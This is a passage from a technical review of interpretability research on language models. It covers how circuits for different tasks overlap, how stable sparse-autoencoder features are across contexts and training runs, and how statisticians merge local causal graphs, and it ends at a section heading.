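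Unrelated tasks shared far fewer nodes. Merullo and colleagues traced a circuit for completing a date range with a later year and another for naming a country's capital. The IOI circuit contained 3 of the 18 nodes in the date circuit and 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit. These overlaps are about 7% and 10% of all nodes in either circuit, the same measure used for the 78%.

The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of GPT-2 XL's ten IOI heads behaved as mover heads on both tasks, a similarity that would be missed by comparing circuits only by which nodes they contain.

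Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found similar sharing among circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In GPT-2 small, all three circuits include the same head for detecting neighbouring members of a sequence and the same MLP block for producing the next one. They also found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. Ablating the heads in any one of that model's three sequence circuits made it fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated random sets of heads. But they ran this test only on sequences and mathematics, so the heads could be specific to ordered quantities or necessary for nearly everything the model does.

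### Measuring consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits for six tasks, most of which have little in common: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The circuits come from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

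They searched each model at two node sizes. The larger nodes were components (234 to 1,188 per model), and the smaller ones were individual neurons inside the MLP blocks (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They scored the nodes with two attribution methods, EAP-IG (introduced earlier) and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal from a modified backward pass.

Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit, Cᵢ, consists of the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit, S, is a consensus circuit containing every node that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. Li and Subramani then calculated four quantities.

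Reuse measures consistency within a task. It is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

reuse = (1/n) · Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Necessity measures how much more damage comes from ablating the task's circuit than from ablating a random set R of the same size and mix of node types, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (acc(R) − acc(S)) / acc(∅)

Here acc(X) is the model's accuracy after a researcher sets the nodes in X to zero, and acc(∅) is its normal accuracy.

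The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

The fourth quantity, J, is the Jaccard index between two tasks' circuits, this time counting nodes instead of edges.

The specificity gap can vary widely between pairs of circuits with the same overlap. Suppose task A's circuit contains three MLP blocks and head H₁, and task B's circuit contains the same three blocks and head H₂. The circuits share three of five nodes, so J = 0.6. The model normally scores 90% on task A. If ablating A's circuit lowers this score to 20% and ablating B's lowers it to 25%, the specificity gap is 70 − 65 = 5 points. But if task A depends mainly on H₁, ablating B's circuit might leave the score at 80%. The gap would then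 be 70 − 10 = 60 points, although J is still 0.6.

Node size also affects the comparison. Suppose instead that each shared MLP block contains one neuron that only task A uses and another that only task B uses. At the neuron level, the two tasks have no nodes in common, and ablating B's neurons doesn't impair performance on A. The circuits now look entirely task-specific, even though the network is the same.

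Li and Subramani found a similar contrast in real models:

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent across a task's prompts but hardly specific to the task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons that recur across a task's prompts make up only a small part of each prompt's circuit. Overlap between tasks averages 0.56 for EAP-IG component circuits and is near zero for most pairs of neuron circuits, with the two closely related ARC sets as an exception. This contrast between component and neuron circuits remained when Li and Subramani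 replaced activations with means instead of zeros.

### How circuit size affects the comparison

The component result is partly due to how much of the model each ablation removes. MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but EAP-IG ranks them so highly that every task's circuit contains more than half of them, and the addition circuit contains all 28. A model without most of its MLP blocks is likely to fail at almost anything, so ablating different circuits would appear equally harmful even if each task used the blocks differently.

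Results from Gemma-2-2B partly support this explanation. Its EAP-IG circuits contain 19 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and have an average specificity gap of 0.4 points, while its RelP circuits contain 4 to 11 and have an average gap of 13.1 points. Including so many blocks also causes a problem for the necessity scores. When a circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks, only two remain outside it, so a random control set drawn from outside the circuit cannot match it as intended.

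Circuit size is only part of the explanation. In another test, Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit, which made the EAP-IG circuits about a third as large. For each pair of tasks, they then ablated the shared components and the exclusive ones separately. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so at least one task does have a specific circuit at the component level.

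The neuron result has a different limitation. In Gemma-2-2B, a prompt's circuit contains about 24,000 neurons, but a task's has only about 2,200 on average. Merging the task circuits would therefore leave out more than 90% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit. Some of these neurons may be interchangeable, as in phantom specialization, but Li and Subramani did not test whether one prompt's neurons could replace another's.

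Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, but this did not solve the problem. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. The main advantage of features was that their circuits needed only about a tenth as many nodes.

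The feature circuit for IOI shows that a consensus circuit can miss the mechanism. It contained 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts, and ablating them all left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

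### Two methods, two circuits

Changing the search method from EAP-IG to RelP changes a circuit more, on average, than changing the task does. The two methods' component circuits for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

This can happen because each method tends to select certain types of component regardless of the task. EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks, so its circuits for different tasks share many of these blocks. RelP computes scores by treating attention patterns and normalization as constants and halving the signal that passes through each MLP block's internal multiplication. Its circuits tend to contain more attention heads in the Gemma models, and generally more components from later layers.

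IOI in Gemma-2-2B is an extreme case. The EAP-IG circuit has 21 MLP blocks and one head, while the RelP circuit has 4 MLP blocks and 17 heads. The two circuits can share at most five nodes, so their overlap cannot exceed 0.13. Yet EAP-IG found exactly the same circuit for IOI and Boolean logic.

If researchers merged EAP-IG circuits for some tasks with RelP circuits for others, differences between the methods would look like differences between the tasks. Using one method throughout avoids this error, but the nodes common to every circuit may then be the ones that method scores highly whatever the task. The choice of method can also determine whether the merged account has a common core. When a component must appear in every prompt's circuit to be counted, the average overlap between tasks falls almost to zero with RelP but stays between 0.36 and 0.80 with EAP-IG. Neither method's scores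 can show which result is right, so researchers would need to ablate or patch the disputed nodes directly.

### What a shared node could mean

A shared node may be part of an algorithm that the model uses for several tasks. The repair experiment is the best evidence of this for IOI and Colored Objects, because Merullo and colleagues used one task's circuit to predict how heads would respond on the other. Overlap alone doesn't show this, and Li and Subramani criticise earlier work for not checking whether shared components were also necessary for unrelated tasks. The results for the date and capitals circuits partly address that criticism. But Merullo and colleagues looked only for heads when comparing IOI with Colored Objects, whereas most of the overlap in the newer study comes from MLP blocks.

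Overlap between small nodes can be more informative. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared how 13 models solve arithmetic problems written in numerals ("44 + 22") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The circuit for each format was the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The average Jaccard index with the numeric circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, all well above the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of that size.

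Models were most accurate on numerals, then English, Spanish and Italian. Those whose English and numeric circuits overlapped more did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. Within a model, the numeric circuit was usually more active on word problems the model solved than on those it failed. When de Varda and colleagues patched the circuit's neurons directly, they again found larger effects on solved problems. They caution that one cannot tell from shared neurons which algorithm they carry out, and they have no theory of why the relationship holds.

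Alternatively, a shared node may provide general machinery that nearly every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six of Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. At the final position of the prompt, one of the heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Such a head is called an attention sink, and its attention pattern has little to do with any particular task. Another head attended mainly to the body of the prompt, often to the digits in addition and the names in IOI. One description of this head, such as "attends to the tokens that matter for the question", might hold for several tasks, but an attention pattern does not show what the head outputs. Li and Subramani did not work out what the 14 MLP blocks do.

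Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether different tasks use the same nodes by keeping a set of nodes fixed instead of searching again for each task. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, varied the number of Bs and Cs, and selected eight heads that carried the effect of these counts on the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then ablated the same heads while the model read 16 short reports, for example about whether an item was open or closed, and answered whether one state had more support than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers and 15.2 for eight heads selected using the reports.

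This is better evidence of reuse than an overlap score, because the heads had a measured effect on a task that wasn't used to select them. But both tasks ended in yes or no, so the heads might weigh evidence or might only help write the answer. A further test suggests that the answer words matter. Heads selected using symbol prompts with "various" or "successful" as the answers removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". A new search using "cat" and "dog" found heads that removed 64%.

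It is also possible that two tasks use different features inside the same MLP block, so that ablating the block harms both. The specificity of neuron and feature circuits supports this explanation, but its contribution is hard to measure because the ablations remove different amounts.

A merged account should treat these possibilities differently. If a node is part of the same algorithm in two tasks, one description can cover both. A node that does general processing also needs only one description, but including it in a task's circuit does not explain what distinguishes that task. If a node has several separate uses, researchers need to split it before merging the circuits. The same MLP block could fit all three cases, depending on which tasks researchers compare.

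Li and Subramani argue that extensive reuse may be a real property of the model, not a failure of circuit discovery. Their specificity test treats overlap as a defect, which assumes that different tasks ought to have different circuits. Training might instead favour operations that a model can use in many situations, such as retrieving something from earlier in the prompt, and this could help it generalise to new tasks. If so, the shared core would be worth studying in its own right. This argument is plausible, and a shared core would make a compact whole-model account more feasible. But researchers would still have to establish what each shared node does, because a low specificity gap cannot distinguish a reusable operation from a large block containing many unrelated ones.

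### The same task in different models

Researchers could save a lot of work if they could use a node's role in one model to resolve conflicts in another. There is some evidence that this could work within a model family, since Merullo and colleagues found the IOI circuit from GPT-2 Small again in GPT-2 Medium. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that across families, the search procedure transfers but the circuit does not.

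Xu studied four tasks in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 small networks in every layer. For each task, Xu selected attention heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with means. Xu then compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

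On IOI, all three models preferred the right name to the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but they depended on different types of head. The table gives the change in the percentage of prompts on which the right name was the model's top choice among all tokens:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name (name movers) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
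| Attend to the repeated name (inhibition) | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The measured effect of inhibition heads in OLMoE depends on the measure used. Ablating them reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 in logits but left the top choice almost unchanged, so comparing models by accuracy alone would suggest that these heads do nothing.

Attention patterns can also be misleading about a head's role. In one task, the prompt states where two people live and the model must name the city for one of them. Xu selected five heads in Pythia that attended to the right city, which would normally suggest that they help produce the answer. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Each head on its own also interfered with the task. Most of them attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu attributes the interference to this.

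OLMoE's previous-token heads resemble general machinery, but an account of the model could not describe them as helpful on every task. Ablating them caused the largest drop in accuracy on three of the four tasks: 58 points on continuing sequences, 38 on matching people to cities and 6 on choosing a later year. On the later-year task, ablating heads selected for that task caused a drop of 5 points. On IOI, ablating the previous-token heads improved accuracy by 26 points.

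Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may use previous-token heads as a basis for many tasks, but the evidence comes from only one such model. The study also used a single training run of each model, so some of the differences between models could come from chance during training rather than from architecture or data. Testing several runs of the same model would help separate these causes.

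## Whether features keep their identity across contexts

Using features as nodes raises a new problem for merging circuits. Suppose a feature drives the answer on news articles in one circuit, and what appears to be the same feature drives the answer on computer code in another. A researcher can join the circuits at that node only if the feature represents the same thing in both. It may not, because the circuits may use dictionaries (the sets of features that sparse autoencoders learn) from different training runs, or because the feature's label may fit one context but not the other.

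### The gluing condition

Sheaf theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when local descriptions fit together. Olivieri and Hernández (2026), in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, apply it to scientific theories, but its central condition is general. Suppose s₁ describes context U₁ and s₂ describes context U₂. The descriptions are compatible if they imply the same thing wherever the contexts overlap:

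s₁ restricted to U₁ ∩ U₂ = s₂ restricted to U₁ ∩ U₂

The gluing condition holds if every set of pairwise compatible local descriptions agrees with exactly one global description. Similarly, the pages of a road atlas form one map if they match wherever they overlap.

Contexts that don't overlap satisfy the condition automatically. In the invented network from the first section, no prompt is both a list and a story, so "H adds" and "H subtracts" never contradict each other. The two claims therefore glue, even though the combined account lacks the edge from S to H.

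Comparing descriptions from different contexts also requires shared coordinates. If each context has its own, researchers need a translation between every pair of neighbouring contexts, and translations that look correct individually can be inconsistent as a set.

### A rotation that relabelling cannot remove

Suppose a model represents some information in a plane in each of three contexts, A, B and C, and each context has its own axes. The translations from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A each rotate the plane by 20 degrees. A feature at 0 degrees in A is then at 20 degrees in B, 40 degrees in C and 60 degrees back in A, where it should be at 0.

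Choosing different axes might seem to solve this. If a researcher adds a, b and c degrees to every angle in A, B and C, the three translations become

20 + b − a, 20 + c − b and 20 + a − c

With a = 0, b = −20 and c = −40, the rotations from A to B and from B to C become zero, but the one from C to A grows to 60 degrees. The three rotations sum to 60 degrees for any choice of a, b and c, because each of these values is added once and subtracted once.

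Mathematicians call this leftover the holonomy of the loop. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (Grover and Bourgerie, 2026) shows that when planes are joined by rotations, a single loop with a leftover rotation means that no nonzero direction keeps its identity everywhere. In spaces with more dimensions, a loop can turn some directions and leave others fixed, and features along the fixed directions still glue.

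### Javidnia's measurements

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, looked for such leftovers in Llama 3.2 3B. The study collected about 200,000 activations from layer 16, each a vector of 3,072 numbers, while the model read prose, web text and code. It sorted them into 128 clusters, which served as the contexts. It then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 32 directions along which each cluster's activations varied most, and took these as the cluster's axes.

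Javidnia then linked each cluster to its nearest neighbours and computed two maps for each link. Q is the rotation or reflection that best converts coordinates in one cluster to coordinates in the other, fitted to activations near the border between them. P is a fixed comparison map that lines up the two sets of axes without using those activations.

The study describes three obstructions to a global account:

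- **Local overload ("jamming").** More features are active at once than the cluster has directions that matter for predicting the next token, so features interfere.
- **Mismatch between neighbours ("shearing").** Q and P disagree. The score is ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k), where k is 32 and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
- **Path dependence (holonomy).** The edge differences PᵀQ, multiplied around a loop, give a matrix h that differs from the identity matrix I. The score is ‖h − I‖ / √(2k).

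A theorem in the study makes holonomy easier to compute by using a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the clusters without forming a loop. Working outwards from one cluster, a researcher can choose axes that remove the difference on every link in the tree. Each remaining link closes one loop, and the difference left on it equals that loop's holonomy. In the example above, the links A–B and B–C form the tree, and the difference left on the link from C to A is 60 degrees.

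In Llama, the largest connected group contained 90 of the 128 clusters and had 84 such loops. After the relabelling, differences on the tree links were about 0.00002. Differences on the other links averaged 4.4 before normalization and matched the separately computed holonomy almost exactly. These results confirm that the code does the algebra correctly, but the algebra would hold for any set of rotations.

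The last column of this table converts the loop score to the angle that would produce it if the loop turned every direction equally:

| Run | Median mismatch | Mean loop score | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 4 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 56° |
| Llama, layer 12 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 35° |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 46° |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 58° |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 45° |
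| Llama, layer 16, random axes | 0.64 | 1.00 | 90° |

Javidnia incorrectly gives the loop score's range as 0 to 1. A loop that reversed every direction would score √2, or about 1.41, and one loop in the random-axes run scored 1.045. An unrelated random rotation would score 1 on average, so the random-axes result is what we would expect when nothing lines up. The 60-degree example scores 0.71. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, had already used a version that divides by 2√k and stays between 0 and 1. On that scale, which the mismatch score also uses, Llama's average at layer 16 is 0.39.

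The average loop score stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 when Javidnia used 64 to 256 clusters and 16 or 32 directions, and between 0.55 and 0.58 with four to eight neighbours per cluster. Five random seeds gave almost the same result, although all five used the same activations and clusters. Removing links with poorly determined maps lowered the score to 0.46, but left only 17 loops.

Other results are less solid. Javidnia proved that some interference was unavoidable in 35 of the 40 Llama clusters tested for overload, but the overload index predicted interference only in Llama (a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.03 in Qwen and −0.08 in Gemma). The mismatch scores also contain an unexplained inconsistency. One link chosen to show that the score is stable has a score of about 0.70, although the reported maximum for all links in that run is 0.37.

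### What the loop score depends on

The loop score has a more serious problem than its range. Q and P both map one cluster to its neighbour, so PᵀQ goes to the neighbour and back. Multiplying these round trips does not carry a feature around the loop, and the theorem assumes maps that lead from one cluster to the next. The result also depends on arbitrary choices, because rotating the axes within one cluster changes that cluster's PᵀQ in a way that the other factors don't cancel. The mismatch score does not have this problem.

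A simple check would be to rotate each cluster's axes at random within its 32-dimensional space, which should not change a valid loop score. The random-axes control instead replaced the spaces. It shows that the scores depend on directions learned from the activations, but not that they would be zero if a global account existed. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis did check for a zero score with their own measure, which follows loops of slightly altered inputs. Purely linear networks, which should have no holonomy, scored almost exactly zero. The researchers also found that allowing reflections, as Javidnia's maps do, can create false holonomy.

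Even a valid non-zero score would not rule out a single dictionary for the layer. All 128 clusters lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space, and a sparse autoencoder's feature is one direction in that space, whichever cluster the activation belongs to. The leftover can arise because each cluster keeps only 32 directions. Similarly, on a globe, an arrow can be carried from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole. If it stays flat against the surface and is never turned, it returns rotated by 90 degrees, even though one set of three-dimensional coordinates describes every point on the trip. Javidnia accepts a related limit, that the result holds only for the fitted maps and the chosen comparison map.

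The study also measures representations, not circuits. It never changes an activation to test whether a feature has different effects in two clusters, and a merged circuit would need to get those effects right. Grover and Bourgerie show why such tests matter. They built networks with rotations between neighbouring nodes and trained them to count triangles in graphs. With more training data, the average rotation left over after going around a triangle grew from 0.02 to 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees). Removing the leftover rotations from trained networks increased their errors, but the size of the leftover rotation predicted neither accuracy nor how much the errors increased. Networks trained without any rotations could do better. A measurable leftover rotation is therefore weak evidence that a network's computation relies on it.

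### Dictionaries from different training runs

A dictionary for the full activation space avoids the problem of translating between clusters, but training does not produce a unique one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations from Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it represents. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two dictionaries twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

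Only 42% of features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. In larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret will not necessarily reappear with another seed.

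Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared features across runs by their decoder vectors alone. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Because unstable features activate less often, they removed four times as many of them as stable ones, and this still did far less damage to the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions.

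As a group, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, though not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. Where it is correct, researchers could merge circuits from different dictionaries by treating the whole subspace as one node, but they would not know what each direction within it does.

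More training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched.

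The number of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. TopK, currently the most common type, keeps a fixed number of features active on each token. An older type, which instead penalizes the total activation, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2 (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity.

Using one fixed dictionary for every circuit gives each feature the same direction throughout and prevents merge conflicts caused by differences between seeds. But the merged account would describe the model in terms of features that another training run might not find. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that agreement between runs is a prerequisite for recovering any true set of features, because if two runs disagree, at least one has not found that set.

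### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones lack entirely and others that resemble features in the smaller ones. It concludes that training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce one correct set of features for every purpose.

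One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how features in Gemma-2-2B represent the first letter of a word. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This split is manageable when merging circuits, because a researcher can treat the two features as one.

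Feature absorption is harder to detect. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most words that do, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", but ablating the feature had little effect if the researchers first removed that component from it. The "short" feature was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general feature supplies for most other S words.

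Absorption happens because training encourages the dictionary to keep few features active. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word "short" with both features requires a total activation of 2. A single feature halfway between them can represent the same sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the single feature. This can happen whenever one feature is active only if another is. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser ones.

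Absorption can create merge conflicts even if every circuit uses the same dictionary. A circuit for spelling most S words would contain the "starts with S" feature, while one for spelling "short" would contain the "short" feature. Their intersection would contain neither feature, and their union would suggest that the model has two ways to find the first letter when it may have only one. This resembles phantom specialization, except that the difference comes from the dictionary rather than the circuit search. Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds might not reveal the problem, because every run is under the same pressure toward absorption and could learn the same gap. Ghosh and colleagues also found that more training data does not reliably reduce absorption.

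Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tried to make dictionaries more consistent by changing how training computes feature activations. A standard sparse autoencoder estimates them in one step with its encoder. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimization problem for each input. ConSDL's agreement between seeds, averaged over two vision and two language settings, was 17.6% higher for feature directions and 35.9% higher for activations than the average of six existing methods. ConSDL also recovered nearly all the known features in artificial data, even with large dictionaries, where the standard methods often failed.

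However, those artificial features were active independently of one another, so the test did not include the hierarchies that cause absorption. ConSDL still penalizes total activation when selecting which features to use, so it may learn the same "short" feature in every run, with "starts with S" absorbed into it.

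## How statistics joins local causal graphs into one

Two circuits built from the same features can still differ on whether an edge exists, and a merged graph has to include that edge or leave it out. Statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem for more than two decades, because many causal graphs are too large to learn in one piece. In *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021), Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues put the number of possible acyclic graphs for just eight variables at about 790 billion. One common solution is to learn a small graph around each variable and then join them.

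Statisticians usually have only a table of measurements and can't intervene, so they infer causes from patterns of dependence. Circuit researchers can intervene on any node and already know the direction of every edge. Much of the statistical work aims to find edge directions, which matters less for circuits, but both fields have to decide whether an edge exists when two local searches disagree.

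### What data reveal about a causal graph

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles in which each node is a random variable. It specifies how each variable's probability distribution depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. In a causal reading, an arrow from A to B means A directly affects B.

The graph determines which variables are independent. In the chain A → B → C, knowing A helps to predict C, but it stops helping once we know B. The same is true of the fork A ← B → C. In the collider A → B ← C, however, A and C are independent until we know B, and then they become dependent. Suppose a machine stops if and only if its fuse or its motor fails, and the two failures are unrelated. If the machine has stopped and we find that the fuse is fine, we know that the motor has failed.

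The chain and the fork imply the same independences, so measurements alone can't distinguish them. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. All graphs in a class have the same skeleton (the edges without their directions) and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them.

Inferring a graph from independences requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that cancel out. If A raises C by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through B, A and C look independent even though A affects C along two paths.

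The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest. Under the faithfulness assumption, the blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, which statisticians call spouses. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Selection for Efficient Local-to-Global Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, give the example of lung cancer, whose blanket contains smoking and genetics (parents), coughing and fatigue (children), and allergy (a spouse). Given these five, no other variable in the network helps predict lung cancer.

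### Searching around each variable

Local-to-global learning has three steps. The first finds each variable's neighbours, which are its parents and children, without determining which are which. The second joins the lists of neighbours into a skeleton. The third orients the edges that form colliders, then orients the rest so that they create no cycles and, if possible, no new colliders.

*Local Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (Niinimäki and Parviainen, 2012) introduced a method of this kind called SLL (score-based local learning). To find the neighbours of a target variable t, SLL starts with an empty list and examines the other variables one at a time. At each step, it finds the best-scoring graph for t, the variables on the list and the new variable. The score rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. SLL keeps the variables joined to t in that graph on the list and discards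 the others.

With unlimited data, this search keeps every true neighbour, but it may also keep a false one. Niinimäki and Parviainen illustrate this with a five-variable graph. A graph with the properties they describe has these six arrows:

t → u, w → u, u → v, w → v, t → s, v → s

No edge joins t and v, but t affects v through u, so the two are dependent. Holding u fixed blocks that path, but it also makes t and w dependent, because both affect u (u is a collider), and w also affects v. For example, if u is the sum of t and w and we fix u at 10, a higher t means a lower w, which changes v. To make t and v independent, we have to fix both u and w.

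The search around t can easily miss this. Since t and w are independent, the search discards w, and the remaining variables can't separate t from v. Fixing s doesn't help, because s is another collider between t and v. So v stays on t's list. The search around v keeps both u and w, because both are true neighbours of v, and therefore drops t. The two searches give different results for the edge between t and v, and more data would not resolve the conflict.

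The result can also depend on the order in which the search examines variables. If the search around t examines w after both u and v, the best graph for these four variables has no edge between t and v, so the search removes v from the list. If it examines w first, v stays on the list.

Niinimäki and Parviainen conjectured that checking both lists would remove all such errors when data are unlimited. Gao, Fadnis and Campbell (2017) later proved in *Local-to-Global Bayesian Network Structure Learning* that any false neighbours on a variable's list must be its descendants. Two variables can't be descendants of each other in a graph without cycles, so a false edge can appear on only one of the two lists.

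### The AND rule

The AND rule keeps an edge only if each variable is on the other's list. According to Kitson and colleagues, this is the usual way to resolve such conflicts. Niinimäki and Parviainen use it in SLL+C, which then uses the colliders it finds to orient the edges. In the five-variable example, the AND rule removes the false edge between t and v and keeps all six true edges.

With limited data, though, one wrong list is enough to delete a true edge. Suppose each search has a 90% chance of finding a true neighbour and a 5% chance of listing a particular false one. If errors are independent, the AND rule, which keeps an edge only if both searches find it, keeps 81% of true edges and 0.25% of false ones. The OR rule, which keeps an edge if either search finds it, keeps 99% of true edges and about 10% of false ones. In practice the rules would differ less, because both searches use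 the same data and tend to make the same mistakes.

Limited data can also cause conflicts between colliders. Suppose the skeleton is A – B – C – D. One set of tests indicates a collider at B, which requires C → B, and another indicates a collider at C, which requires B → C, so at least one must be wrong. SLL+C processes colliders one at a time and skips any that would create a cycle, so it keeps whichever of the two it processes first.

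The PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests, also resolves the clash by processing order. A variant called PC-Stable marks the disputed edge with arrowheads at both ends, and another called PC-MAX keeps the collider with the stronger statistical support.

Order can affect the skeleton as well. PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge when it finds a set of neighbours that makes the pair independent. If it deletes a true edge, later tests have fewer neighbours to choose from, so they may miss the set that would remove a false edge. PC-Stable avoids some of this by updating the lists of neighbours only after it has finished all tests with conditioning sets of a given size.

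Kitson and colleagues describe simulations in which Colombo and Maathuis ran both algorithms on the same data with the variables in 20 random orders. With 1,000 variables and only 50 samples, PC-Stable made fewer errors and its results varied much less between orders. With 50 variables and 1,000 samples, the two performed about equally well.

The results of the circuit search algorithm ACDC also depend on order, since they changed when Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads. But delaying deletions, as PC-Stable does, could make ACDC worse. If a node needs only one of its two incoming edges, a search that tested both before deleting anything would delete both and break the circuit. ACDC deletes one before testing the other, so it keeps the second edge and the circuit still works.

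### The OR rule and scored search

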